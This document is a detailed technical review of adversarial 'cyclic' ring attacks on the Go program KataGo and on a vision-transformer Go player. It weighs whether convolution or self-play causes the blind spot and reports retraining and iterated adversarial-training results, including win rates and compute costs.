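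The team considered this only weak evidence against blaming convolution. A network with larger windows may still tend to learn local rules. The networks had also learnt from KataGo's old self-play games, which contained hardly any endangered rings, and a network of any design could have failed under those conditions. Wu's theory does not clearly predict an improvement either, since a total that moves faster can go around the ring more times.

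The adversary's network is some evidence against a representation limit. It is convolutional and has only 6 blocks, too few to relay a count stone by stone around a ring of 40. But it trained on games full of rings, and its estimates of who would win changed gradually, while KataGo's stayed confidently wrong until the end. However, it had learnt to predict who wins against KataGo, not who would win with best play. It may therefore have predicted KataGo's blunders without being able to count a ring's liberties, and it sometimes failed to capture a ring when it could.

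### Self-play as the cause

Wang's team was unsure whether to blame convolution or AlphaZero-style training. In the LessWrong discussion, they quoted the view of researchers who study learning among several players that simple self-play's failure to produce unexploitable programs is "textbook level material". In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that always learns to beat its latest version moves from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but the program never settles on the random mixture of moves that no opponent can exploit.

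Some researchers had argued that in real games like Go, circles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A become rarer as the players get stronger. The adversary forms such a circle at the top level of play, because it beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and ordinary amateurs beat the adversary.

The pass attack also suggests that the cause lies in training. It involves no ring, so the theory of running totals can't explain it. In 250 games against the first adversary, KataGo without search always put its winning chances above 99.5% after its last move, but won only three. The adversary's small convolutional network predicted the results of the same games almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues suspect that these positions were very different from those in KataGo's self-play.

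They also set up a board by hand where Black has several separate columns of stones and can win by connecting them. If White plays between two columns, Black connects those two. Otherwise, Black connects any pair. A beginner can follow this plan, but when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. One missed reply in a long sequence ruins the plan. KataGo's weaknesses therefore extend beyond rings, though this result does not explain why it judges a broken ring correctly and a closed one wrongly.

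At about the same time, a DeepMind team trained an opponent that beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90% of games without search and 65% with 800 visits. Gleave and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the AlphaZero approach is inherently vulnerable, because two teams had found what looked like different weaknesses in two programs. But AlphaZero's network is convolutional too, and the DeepMind paper contains little detail about how the opponent won. The comparison is better evidence that such programs have exploitable weaknesses than of any one cause.

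The writer Gwern responded "Why not both?" to the question of whether convolution or self-play caused the weakness, and described how one could contribute to the other. Suppose a convolutional network cannot learn to recognise rings in general. An opponent exploits it with rings in the top left corner, and further training makes it avoid rings there. The opponent switches to the top right, and the network learns to avoid rings there but forgets about the top left. It can't avoid rings everywhere, because it would then play Go badly, so this cycle of attack and retraining could continue indefinitely.

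In this account, the architecture makes the correct rule hard to find, and the contest between the two players turns that difficulty into an endless cycle. If self-play alone were the cause, a wider range of opponents and positions should eventually fix the problem in any network. Neither side had decisive evidence in 2023. KataGo's evaluations of rings did begin to change within two months of Wu adding such positions to its training, and a transformer the team trained later was also vulnerable.

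### The missing counting circuit

Nobody has yet published direct evidence that KataGo keeps running totals of liberties. That evidence would be channels whose values track the number of liberties along a chain and rise to several times the true number on a ring. Researchers would then need to intervene inside the network, for example by blocking the totals at one stone of a closed ring while leaving the board unchanged. If KataGo's evaluation became correct, that would show that the totals cause the mistake. If it didn't, a shortcut such as "closed rings are safe" would become more plausible.

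*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a 2023 study of Leela Zero, showed that work of this kind is possible in Go networks by identifying a very small set of components that cause the network's judgement of ladders. It also asked whether someone could find a mechanism for counting liberties that explains the cyclic attack. Wu responded by pointing to the theory of running totals, but no one had yet found a circuit that supported it.

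Research from 2025 and 2026 does not appear to have filled the gap, and the closest work concerns other systems. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tests whether a language model can tell if a move leaves a group in atari, meaning with exactly one liberty. In each of 1,000 pairs of positions, the same move left a group in atari in one position but not in the other, and the model got both right in 14.6% of pairs. Its accuracy was lower for larger groups, possibly because it had trouble identifying them and keeping track of their liberties. The test does not show how the model arrives at its answers.

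*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) measures how strongly each part of a chess network's attention layers affects the scores of particular moves, such as knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. As the playing strength increases, the parts that matter most for knight forks lie in deeper layers. Chess has no liberties to count, but similar measurements on a Go network could show which layers lead it to rate a closed ring as safe.

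## Training on cyclic positions, 2022 to 2024

If KataGo misjudges rings only because endangered ones are so rare in its training games, adding more of them should fix the problem. Wu began doing this in December 2022, soon after Wang and colleagues disclosed the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues later attacked the retrained networks and also tried much heavier training themselves. After both kinds of training, KataGo beat the attacks it had trained on but lost to new ones, most of which used a slightly different ring. The win rates and compute figures here come from the AAAI 2025 proceedings version of Tseng and colleagues' paper, including its appendices, unless the sentence cites another source.

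### Rings as starting positions

KataGo's self-play games normally begin with an empty board, but Wu made a small share of them begin with a ring already in place. At first this share was 0.08%, using hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. It grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other rings that KataGo misjudged. *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 post by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the attacks, also describes training on a mix of positions from the adversary's games and from online players.

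KataGo already used this method for other rare positions, starting about 14% of its games from them. The method had corrected KataGo's play in the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner opening. But the Flying Dagger is a single opening with many branches, whereas a ring can have almost any size and shape.

Self-play no longer has to produce a ring, because one is already on the board. The game can still end with the wrong result, because both players share the same misjudgement. If the ring is a few moves from capture, search can find the capture, and the result contradicts the network's evaluation. Once the network learns to recognise those late positions, search can use its evaluations to find the danger a little earlier.

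Wu, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, called this a "very early experiment" to see whether a tiny share of extra positions would force the network to learn about rings.

Go players were already discussing how the training might turn out. One participant in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* compared the attacks to those on image classifiers, where training on one pattern of noise leaves the network just as vulnerable to a slightly different one. But the attacks on KataGo had so far fallen into a few clear categories, so perhaps it could learn these one by one until nothing obvious was left. The network would only have to be roughly right about rings, since search could correct the remaining errors.

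Two months into the experiment, Wu reported in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* a "dramatic shift" in KataGo's policy and value on many ring positions. The predictions were still improving with each new network, though some kinds of ring seemed harder to learn than others. Wu took this as a sign that such rings had previously appeared in far fewer than a few tenths of a percent of games.

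By May 2023, the original attack had largely stopped working. The 2022 network had lost every test game to it, but the new network won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%), according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the team's website. Both networks played without search, so the improvement must be in the network itself. The new network was also larger, with 60 blocks instead of 40, but the attack's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps with the added positions, so the positions are a more likely cause than the size.

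This is good evidence that a gap in training coverage was part of the problem. It also shows that a convolutional network can evaluate at least some large rings correctly, so a limit on what the architecture can represent can't explain the original failure on those rings.

The team then trained the old adversary further against the May 2023 network. The adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 (17.5%) at 100,000. It still captured rings, but now built them near the middle of one side instead of in a corner. If a convolutional network has learnt a general rule, moving an identical ring should make little difference to it. However, the nearby edges and surrounding groups also changed, so the new location may not be what fooled KataGo.

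### New attacks on the retrained KataGo

Tseng's team next attacked KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024. These had trained on 3.3 and 4.7 times as many positions since Wu added the rings as the May 2023 network had. The total by May 2024 was about 1.26 billion positions. If between 0.08% and 0.3% of those came from games that started with a ring, that is roughly one to four million.

The first new cyclic attack, which the team calls the continuous attack, trained for several months against each new KataGo network as it came out. It won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Its stones inside the ring nearly always formed the same shape, while the original attack used more varied shapes. The team suspects that KataGo's training had left fewer rings that worked against it.

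The website's page *Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which the adversary formed a group in the centre, which KataGo had loosely surrounded by move 98. The adversary then completed its inner shape and began to surround KataGo's ring of stones. KataGo's last chance to escape came at move 210, and it lost the ring at move 217, despite using 65,536 visits per move.

The team also found an attack that doesn't use rings, the gift attack. It takes advantage of the superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier position of the board:

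1. KataGo adds a stone to a single trapped stone, for no good reason.
2. The adversary captures both with one stone.
3. KataGo would like to recapture that stone, but this would restore the board to how it looked before the gift, so the rule forbids it.
4. The adversary uses the extra time to make a second eye, and a group that should have died lives.

In one game, KataGo made such a gift at move 344, which revived a dead group. KataGo still seemed to be winning, but it made another on the other side of the board at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits that network needs for superhuman play. It was much less effective when KataGo searched more than about 1,000 positions per move.

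Wu found that the network's outputs for these positions stayed the same when the superko rule changed. Similar shapes occur in ordinary games, where the gift is usually harmless because the moves came in a different order. Wu's best guess was that the network had overgeneralised from those games. This would be another learning bias that self-play rarely corrects, but one unrelated to counting liberties around a ring.

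In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits. Tseng's team then trained another adversary, which beat the May 2024 network with a larger, oblong ring. The table compares the attacks. Its training totals include the earlier adversary that each attack started from.

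| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attack's win rate | Attack's training cost as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original attack, trained further | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Gift | 512 | 0% | 4% |
| May 2024 | Continuous | 4,096 | 3% | 11% |
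| May 2024 | Big ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Big ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

For anyone who already had the 2023 adversary, the big-ring attack took even less compute than the table indicates. The extra training took 293 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.7% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network. The adversary was still improving when the team stopped training it.

The December 2023 network was probably already vulnerable to big rings. The same adversary won 35% of its games against that network at 65,536 visits, without having trained against it. The continuous attack, which had trained against KataGo networks from that period, won only 27%. Its training had apparently converged on one kind of ring when another would have worked better.

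Pelrine, the strong amateur on the team, learnt all three attacks from game records. The gift attack worked for him only when KataGo didn't search. He failed more than 20 times with the continuous attack before beating the December 2023 network at 512 visits. He beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with the big ring.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had to keep its general play strong, so they could use only a small share of its training games for cyclic positions. Tseng's team tried a more intensive method, iterated adversarial training, in which an attacker and a defender take turns training. The first defender was the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues had beaten, and the first attacker was their cyclic adversary.

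The team ran nine rounds of training. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped rising. The attacker then trained against a frozen copy of the improved defender until it won most games or used up its computing budget.

This has an advantage over starting games from hand-written positions, because the defender faces an opponent that can build and capture a ring. No one has to collect the positions either. But each game takes many moves to reach the ring, so the defender learns less from each one.

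Training the defenders took 282 V100 days over all nine rounds, while training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as many. In one round, the defender took only eight V100 days to train, and the attacker that followed took 1,195. At 256 visits, each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it was training on, but rarely all of them. The defenders remained vulnerable at four visits.

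The training slightly reduced general strength. At 4,096 visits, the final defender lost 66% of its games to the original KataGo network, though it was still clearly superhuman.

Each defender could still beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, probably because the training data still included games against them, but the next attacker found a ring that worked. The defenders therefore did not fit Gwern's account of the problem, in which a network would learn to avoid one kind of ring, then forget it while learning about the next.

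The rings differed in ways that would hardly matter to a human:

- The first attacker built a small living group inside the ring, and the second a very large one.
- In rounds four to six, the attacker claimed territory of its own and let KataGo invade it, which cut off a small group and formed a ring around it.
- In rounds seven and eight, the group inside contained kos, shapes in which the players could capture single stones back and forth if the rules did not forbid immediate recapture.
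- The ninth attacker placed four stones in a small diamond and let KataGo surround them.

The ninth attacker was the best test of the final defender because no defender had trained against it. It won 59% of its games when the final defender used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536, although the attacker had never faced more than 512 visits in training.

The team also trained two separate attackers against the final defender. One started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learnt to use rings, and it had no access to the earlier defenders. It still learnt a cyclic attack, which the team calls the atari attack because the attacker leaves many of its own stones in atari, open to immediate capture.

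The atari attack leads KataGo to build a ring that includes bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two parallel pairs of stones with two empty points between them. It is normally a strong connection because if the opponent plays on one point, the owner can play on the other. After surrounding the ring, the adversary threatens to split a joint. KataGo could save the ring by capturing one of the stones in atari, but it connects the joint instead, which fills the ring's own liberties. In a game on the website's page *Iterated adversarial training*, KataGo made such connections at moves 218 and 220, then a fatal mistake at move 222. The adversary captured everything on the next move.

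The other attacker starts by passing for several moves, so the team calls it the stalling attack. It then builds a fairly conventional ring, much like the original adversary's. It is unclear why the passing helps.

| Attack on the final defender | Defender's visits | Attack's win rate | Attack's training cost as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
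| Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Atari | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Stalling | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Stalling | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

The defence helped somewhat. Both separate attackers did badly against a defender with 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary had won 97% of its games against the undefended network at the same number of visits.

However, their failure is only weak evidence that few gaps remained. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight also did poorly against the defenders they trained on, yet the ninth attacker later beat all of those defenders. An attacker can also improve suddenly during training, as the original adversary did.

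### Many kinds of cyclic fight

Gwern wondered in 2024 whether the new attacks exposed fundamentally different problems. Wu replied that the atari attack and the one Tseng's team had trained against a transformer were both still cyclic attacks. According to Wu, the variety an adversary finds is largely arbitrary, because once it has one that works, there is little pressure to find another.

Wu listed some of the ways cyclic fights differ. The ring may have a large eye, a small eye or none. Its stones may be solidly or loosely connected. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled. The ring may be racing an outside group for liberties, trying to make eyes, or both. Either side may gain time from a ko. If every combination is possible, these five features give 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 kinds of fight, before counting the size of the ring or the number of liberties each group has.

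Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, and some are difficult even for professionals. But self-play produces them all the time, so KataGo trains on them. Wu thought too little of what it learns from them carries over to rings, which leaves it with many separate weaknesses.

If Wu is right, a successful attack reveals little about how many weaknesses remain. An adversary would win about as often against a network that misjudges one easily provoked kind of ring as against one that misjudges a hundred kinds. The big-ring attack shows that KataGo still had at least one serious weakness in May 2024, but not whether it had learnt to handle most other rings.

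Tseng and colleagues point out that in the main cyclic attacks they studied, a human could capture the group inside the ring, which had few liberties and no good defence. A player who can beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all, so the number of varieties does not by itself explain why KataGo handles them badly. KataGo's training did not produce an equally general method, or at least not one that it applied reliably.

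### A hard rule or separate patches

KataGo may be slowly learning a general rule for rings and not have seen enough of them yet, or it may be learning a separate patch for each kind of ring while still applying its old rule to the rest. In early 2023, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had raised the similar question of whether KataGo's concept of a living group had one or two bugs, or errors in so many places that someone could always train a new attack.

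Training on some rings seems to have helped the defenders with others, up to a point. None of the nine defenders trained against the continuous attack, but each of the first four did better against it than the one before. Later defenders did not improve further, though the final one lost only 5% of its games against that attack.

The reverse test went worse. The ninth attacker won 66% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096, though it had never trained against that network. A year of training on other rings had given the network little protection against this one. The continuous attack may also have won few games against the final defender because it depends on one precise shape that a different opponent doesn't help to build, rather than because the defender had learned to handle it.

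Tseng's team concludes that KataGo's knowledge does not "generalize smoothly" between kinds of ring. That conclusion fits the patches better than the idea that KataGo learned a general rule, but the adversaries' win rates exaggerate the problem, because each adversary searches for positions the network still misjudges. A network that judged 99% of rings correctly could still lose most games to an attacker that specialised in the other 1%.

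Neither experiment supplied rings that were both plentiful and varied. KataGo's positions came from several sources, but only a few tenths of a percent of its games started from them. The nine defenders played an attacker in 18% of their games, but each attacker mostly repeated the same kind of ring. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a fully robust program. The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to train the attackers.

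A gap in the training data is therefore part of the cause, but a learning bias probably contributes too. If the right rule were easy for these networks to learn, KataGo should have learned from millions of positions to handle a larger version of a ring it could already handle. Its uneven gains look more like those of a network that first learns exceptions to its old rule.

A better test would measure accuracy on kinds of ring that the network had never trained on. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025) does this for simpler tactics in Go and Gomoku, a game about placing five stones in a row. It tests networks separately on new examples of familiar patterns and on patterns absent from training. It also groups positions that are rotations or reflections of each other before splitting them into training and test sets, so that no test position is a rotated or mirrored copy of a training position.

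For rings, researchers could sort positions by features like those on Wu's list and leave some combinations out of training. They would need positions close enough to the end of the game for exhaustive search to establish the right answer. Some of the rings should be safe, because a network that had only learnt to treat every large ring as endangered would also do well against these attacks. Each position should also be paired with a copy in which one changed stone breaks the ring, to check that the network can handle the rest of the position.

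If KataGo were learning a general rule, training on more kinds of rings should also raise its accuracy on unfamiliar kinds. If it were learning a separate fix for each kind, its accuracy would rise on the familiar kinds and barely change on the others.

Learning speed could be another clue, since a network that is forming a general rule should need fewer examples for each new kind of ring. KataGo did learn to beat the continuous attack faster than it had learnt to beat the original. But the continuous attack used nearly the same shape every time, which would also have made it easier to memorise.

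## The same attack against a transformer, 2024

Adding rings to KataGo's training changed the games it learnt from but left the network convolutional. For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues kept KataGo's self-play training method but built a Go player around a vision transformer, then attacked it with rings.

The transformer learnt only from games that transformers had played, so this trial tested the theory that convolution causes the mistake much more directly than the earlier trial with larger convolution windows.

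The transformer also lost to rings. *Beyond the Board* explains that the team had hoped attention would cope better with rings too large for convolution's local view.

### From board to tokens

The transformer receives the same inputs as KataGo. Each point on the board has 22 yes-or-no features, including the colour of any stone there, the recent moves and possible ladders. Another 19 numbers describe the whole game, including the rules in force and which of the last five moves were passes. The program copies these 19 to every point, so each point has 41 numbers.

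A transformer works on lists of numbers called tokens, and here each token represents a 2×2 square of board points. The program adds an empty row and column to make the board 20×20, cuts it into 100 squares, and converts the 164 numbers for each square into a token of 384 numbers. In each of the 16 layers, attention updates every token using information from all the others, and a small network then processes each token separately. A last step turns the tokens back into one list per board point, and KataGo's usual output layers compute the policy and value from these lists.

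Using 100 tokens instead of 361 cuts the number of pairs that attention compares from about 130,000 to 10,000. But each token then has to describe four points, including which of its stones touch stones in the next square.

Tseng and colleagues chose this design after trying 21 combinations of settings, with squares ranging from a single point to the whole board. They compared how fast the candidates learnt from KataGo's training data, not how well they judged rings. KataGo's games therefore influenced the design, but the final network did not train on them.

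The team trained three networks in sequence, with 4, 8 and 16 layers. Each larger network first learnt from the games of the smaller ones and then played its own. The team also trained a small convolutional network with the same settings as a control.

| | Transformer | Convolutional control | KataGo, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers or blocks | 16 | 10 | 40 |
| Parameters | 29 million | 3 million | 47 million |
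| Training steps | 650 million | 419 million | 11.8 billion |
| Training compute (V100 days) | 563 | 121 | About 21,700 |

The figure for KataGo is the team's later estimate, which is higher than the one Wang and colleagues used. By that estimate, the transformer used about 2.6% as much compute as KataGo.

Transformers learnt less efficiently at this scale. The control learnt faster than the 4-layer transformer and ended up slightly stronger than the 8-layer one, which has five times as many parameters.

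### How strong the transformer was

The team estimated the transformer's strength by playing it against several KataGo networks at different amounts of search. With 32,768 visits per move, it was 1,125 Elo points stronger than the 2022 KataGo network without search. Wang and colleagues had rated that network 2,738 on a scale for human professionals, so the transformer's estimated rating is 3,863, slightly below the highest rating any human had reached, 3,877. At 65,536 visits, the estimate rises to 3,974, which is superhuman.

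KataGo's December 2023 network is superhuman at 64 visits, so the transformer needed roughly 1,000 times as much search to reach that level. The transformer was a much weaker network than KataGo's, and the extra search compensated for that.

The transformer also played people, using 65,536 visits across 64 parallel threads. Running the search in parallel is faster but makes the play somewhat weaker, and the team estimated this version's rating at about 3,848. It played 1,000 ranked games on the KGS server and reached ninth place, ahead of several KataGo bots. Strong professionals rarely play there, so the team also paid for three games against professionals. The transformer beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, by 12 points. It lost its first game against Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, and won the second by 4 points.

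### Rings against the transformer

The original adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, enough search for the transformer to play at a professional level. More search lowered the adversary's win rate. The team's web page *Vision transformer* shows four of the adversary's wins, by 86.5 to 130.5 points, and four of its losses, by 261.5 to 337.5. The scores were as lopsided as in the games against KataGo.

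The adversary's 2.5% win rate against the transformer does not show that attention helped, even though the rate against KataGo was 97%. Wang and colleagues reported that the same adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two convolutional programs it had not trained on. The three low rates are not strictly comparable, because Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo searched far more than 512 positions per move.

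The team then trained the adversary further against the transformer, which at first played without search. They doubled the transformer's visits whenever the adversary was winning often enough, up to 2,048. The resulting adversary won 78% of its games against the transformer at 65,536 visits, 32 times the training maximum.

This extra training took 409 V100 days, or 73% of the compute used to train the transformer itself. The attacks on KataGo had used a far smaller percentage, but mainly because KataGo had trained for so long. The higher figure is therefore not evidence that the transformer was hard to attack.

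In the new attack, the ring forms nearer the centre of the board, with a small group inside it and another wall of stones around it, so the board becomes very crowded. In one game on the team's page, the adversary claimed the centre at move 17 and had finished its inner group by move 49. The transformer surrounded that group, completing the ring at move 248. It captured the inner group at move 255, which would normally make a ring safe, but the adversary played back into the space and formed a new group there. By move 283 the transformer could no longer save the ring, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

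Kellin Pelrine beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits, and found this easier than any of the attacks on the retrained KataGo networks. Pelrine set up the inner group by move 56 and gave the stones around the ring plenty of liberties, so that the transformer would have to detect the danger early. It failed to do so and resigned at move 244.

The team also built a ring position on an 11×11 board in which Black is winning. Over ten trials at 512 visits, the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. When the team swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which is about right. So the closed ring triggers the error in the transformer, as it does in KataGo. With 2,048 visits, the transformer evaluated the closed ring correctly too.

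### The flying dagger

The transformer's loss to Ryan Li had nothing to do with rings. Li began the Flying Dagger, a difficult corner opening that had also troubled early versions of KataGo, at move 8. The transformer made small errors at first and more serious ones at moves 34, 36 and 38. Li had a considerable lead by move 61, and the transformer never caught up. The team asked Li to avoid the opening in the second game, and Li declined it when the transformer offered it at move 11.

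KataGo's developers had dealt with this weakness by supplying positions for self-play, as they later did with rings. According to KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, 5 to 10% of the data for one set of networks came from such positions, some of them from human games. In some positions, KataGo also searched a suggested move more deeply than it otherwise would have. In *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, lightvector explains that KataGo plays the positions out and judges the moves for itself.

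The team didn't have these special starting positions, so it trained the transformer without them. The transformer had the same weakness that KataGo had before training on those positions. Evidently, a convolutional network and a transformer can share a weakness because their self-play games lack the same positions. KataGo's repair didn't require a change of architecture.

This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one game. The Flying Dagger is hard for everyone, and a player weaker than KataGo might misplay it for ordinary reasons. The team also did not test whether adding the missing positions to the transformer's training would improve its play.

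Training on extra positions corrected KataGo's play in the Flying Dagger opening but left it vulnerable to new varieties of ring. Positions missing from its training could therefore explain most of its weakness in the Flying Dagger, but only part of its weakness against rings.

### What the experiment rules out

In an early version of their paper, Tseng and colleagues wrote that the result "definitively shows" that a convolutional architecture is not the cause of the weakness. In the published version, they still present the convolutional theory as disproved, but leave open whether a much deeper transformer or some other architecture would solve the problem. They name self-play as a likely remaining cause.

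The experiment rules out convolution as a necessary cause, because the transformer also misjudged rings. Replacing convolution with attention is therefore not enough to fix the problem.

Convolution may still contribute to the blind spot. Two networks can make the same mistake for different reasons, or for a shared reason that one of them finds easier to overcome. For example, convolution might double the number of ring examples a network needs before it learns the right rule. The transformer's training included no special ring positions, so such an advantage would not have shown up. In the same year, ResTNet, a hybrid of convolution and attention, did better on ring positions than a convolutional network of similar size.

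Attention may also have its own bias. The small transformers that Ye and colleagues trained on graph connectivity learnt a faulty shortcut. A transformer trained on Go could have done the same, for example by treating every large closed ring as safe.

The transformer may use a different rule from KataGo's. In Wu's theory, KataGo passes liberty counts from stone to stone. An attention layer has less need to do this, though it could learn to by attending mainly to neighbouring squares. The attacks and test positions show which boards the transformer gets wrong, but not how it reaches its answers.

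The attack trained against the transformer also beat the convolutional control easily, so it does not depend on anything specific to attention. This makes it more likely that the two failures share a cause, which could be a similar rule, similar gaps in the training games, or both.

### Other things the two networks share

Both networks may make this mistake because of their input. They receive marks on groups with one, two or three liberties, and might have learnt to treat unmarked groups as safe. Tseng and colleagues did not train a transformer without these marks. But copies of AlphaZero such as ELF OpenGo, which receive only the stones of recent positions and whose turn it is, also misjudge rings, so the marks aren't necessary for the mistake, though they may affect it.

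The transformer was deliberately trained by self-play, as KataGo was. It used the same kind of search, learnt from the results of its own games, and started without the rare positions that KataGo's developers had collected. Its games probably contained as few endangered rings as KataGo's did before December 2022. This lack of examples alone could explain the transformer's failure, but so could a learning bias that both architectures share.

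KataGo's games are a less serious worry. If the transformer had learnt from them, it could have inherited a convolutional network's judgement, and the test would have meant little. The team did train a separate 16-layer transformer on those games, and it was about 277 Elo points stronger at 300 visits, but they did not use it for the attacks. KataGo's data influenced only the choice of design.

The transformer was also weaker than KataGo and trained for much less time, and it was still improving when the team stopped. A better-trained one might have learnt to judge rings. To check, the team ran both attacks against versions saved during training. The weakness appeared early and showed no sign of shrinking. The attacks became less successful each time a larger network with random weights took over, but their success rate recovered quickly as the new network learnt from the smaller one's games.

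An untrained network doesn't surround the adversary's inner group in an orderly fashion, so it may never build a ring to lose, and it loses in other ways instead. This is a simpler explanation than that the networks learned the mistake from those games. Across the range of saved versions the team tested, ordinary improvement did not remove the weakness, and KataGo, which trained for far longer, had it too.

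The convolutional control gives the fairest comparison of the two architectures because it used the same training settings as the transformer. It became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, and the team concludes that transformers may be "marginally more robust" at a given strength. Even this small advantage is uncertain, because the original adversary had learnt to beat a convolutional network and may work better against that architecture. The two networks also differed in size, and each learnt from its own games.

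The team also addresses the possible objection that 16 layers may be too few to trace a large ring. If so, the transformer should do better on small boards, where rings are shorter, yet the attack still worked on 13×13 boards and the transformer misjudged the 11×11 position. This is a good argument against a simple shortage of layers. A square ring seven points wide has 24 stones, and the two farthest apart are 12 steps away along the ring, so 16 layers would be enough even if information moved only one stone per layer.

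The argument applies less to the 2×2 squares. If a ring moves one point to the right, its stones fall into the squares differently, and the network has to recognise the same connections in new combinations. A convolutional network doesn't have this difficulty, because it applies the same weights at every point. The transformer's coarse tokens, rather than attention, could make it worse at handling rings. Testing this would take a second transformer with one token per point, which would need about 13 times as many attention pairs.

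### A cleaner comparison

To measure what convolution contributes, researchers would need to train a convolutional network and a transformer on the same games. The games should come from players of both designs, or from some other source, so that neither network learns mainly from the mistakes of its own design. Both networks should have the same inputs and one list of numbers per board point. Since training runs vary, each design would need several runs with different random starting weights.

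The researchers would then build several collections of games with correct results, varying the share that contain endangered rings, for example 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The collection without rings would repeat the 2024 experiment under fairer conditions. The others would show how many examples each architecture needs.

The networks also have to be equally strong. One way to ensure this is to train several sizes of each and compare pairs that predict moves and winners equally well in ordinary positions. The main test should run without search, because search can hide a network's mistakes in some positions but not others. Like the test proposed for KataGo's retrained networks, it would use unfamiliar rings, each paired with a copy in which the ring is broken.

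If convolutional networks and transformers of equal strength must train on about the same number of rings before they judge new ones correctly, convolution adds little to the problem. If the transformers need a tenth as many, convolution makes the right rule harder to learn, even though a transformer without those examples fails too. If both keep failing at 10%, the cause is probably something they share other than missing positions.

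Fixed games leave out part of the problem, because a self-play program's own play determines what it learns from next. A second stage could continue each network's training through self-play from the same starting positions, then train new attackers against both with equal compute. These attackers should start from random weights, because the adversary that Tseng's team used had already trained for more than 2,000 V100 days to beat a convolutional network.

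## Mixing convolution and attention in Go and chess, 2022 to 2026

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, came close to a fair comparison of the two architectures. They trained a convolutional Go network and a partly attention-based one, ResTNet, on the same games, then tested both on rings. ResTNet did much better but still lost about a quarter of the games that began with a ring on the board.

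### How ResTNet combines the two

ResTNet is a stack of residual blocks (R) and transformer blocks (T). An R block is the usual pair of 3×3 convolutional layers, and a T block is built around an attention layer. The attention layer has four heads, which are separate sets of attention weights applied in parallel. It also learns how the relative position of two points should affect the attention between them, because attention alone ignores where points are.

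Each board point is one token, so passing data between convolution and attention blocks only requires reshaping a grid into a list or back. The pure transformer of 2024 packed four points into each token.

Ju and colleagues first compared eleven arrangements of six blocks on a 9×9 board. Each network trained on a million self-play games and then played 2,000 games against four KataGo networks, with two seconds per move. The table shows eight of the eleven.

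| Order of blocks | Win rate | Time per evaluation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRRRRR (convolution only) | 54.6% | 3.1 ms | 7.1 million |
| RRRRRT | 56.0% | 3.7 ms | 6.6 million |
| RRRRTT | 51.8% | 4.2 ms | 6.0 million |
| RRRTRT | 49.1% | 4.6 ms | 6.0 million |
| RRTRRT | 60.8% | 4.6 ms | 6.0 million |
| TRRRRT | 43.9% | 4.6 ms | 6.0 million |
| RTTTTT | 31.2% | 6.3 ms | 4.0 million |
| TTTTTT (attention only) | 39.9% | 8.1 ms | 3.4 million |

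The networks had equal time, and the attention-only network took more than two and a half times as long per evaluation as the convolutional one, so it searched fewer positions. Its 39.9% result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it judged positions badly. The best mixture won more games than the convolutional network despite being slower and having fewer parameters.

The order of the blocks seems to matter a great deal. Moving the first T block back one place, from RRTRRT to RRRTRT, lowered the win rate by almost 12 percentage points. Ju and colleagues suggest that the repeating pattern balances local and global information. But they report only one result per arrangement, and the margins of error, about 2 points, account for chance in the games but not for differences between training runs. Picking the best of eleven networks also favours one that happened to train well.

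The advantage held on the larger 19×19 Go board. The team compared a convolutional network of ten R blocks with a ResTNet arranged RRRTRRTRRT. To save computation, they trained both on a million games between strong human players on the Go server Tygem. Against four early KataGo networks of ten blocks each, the convolutional network won 53.6% of its games and ResTNet won 60.9%.

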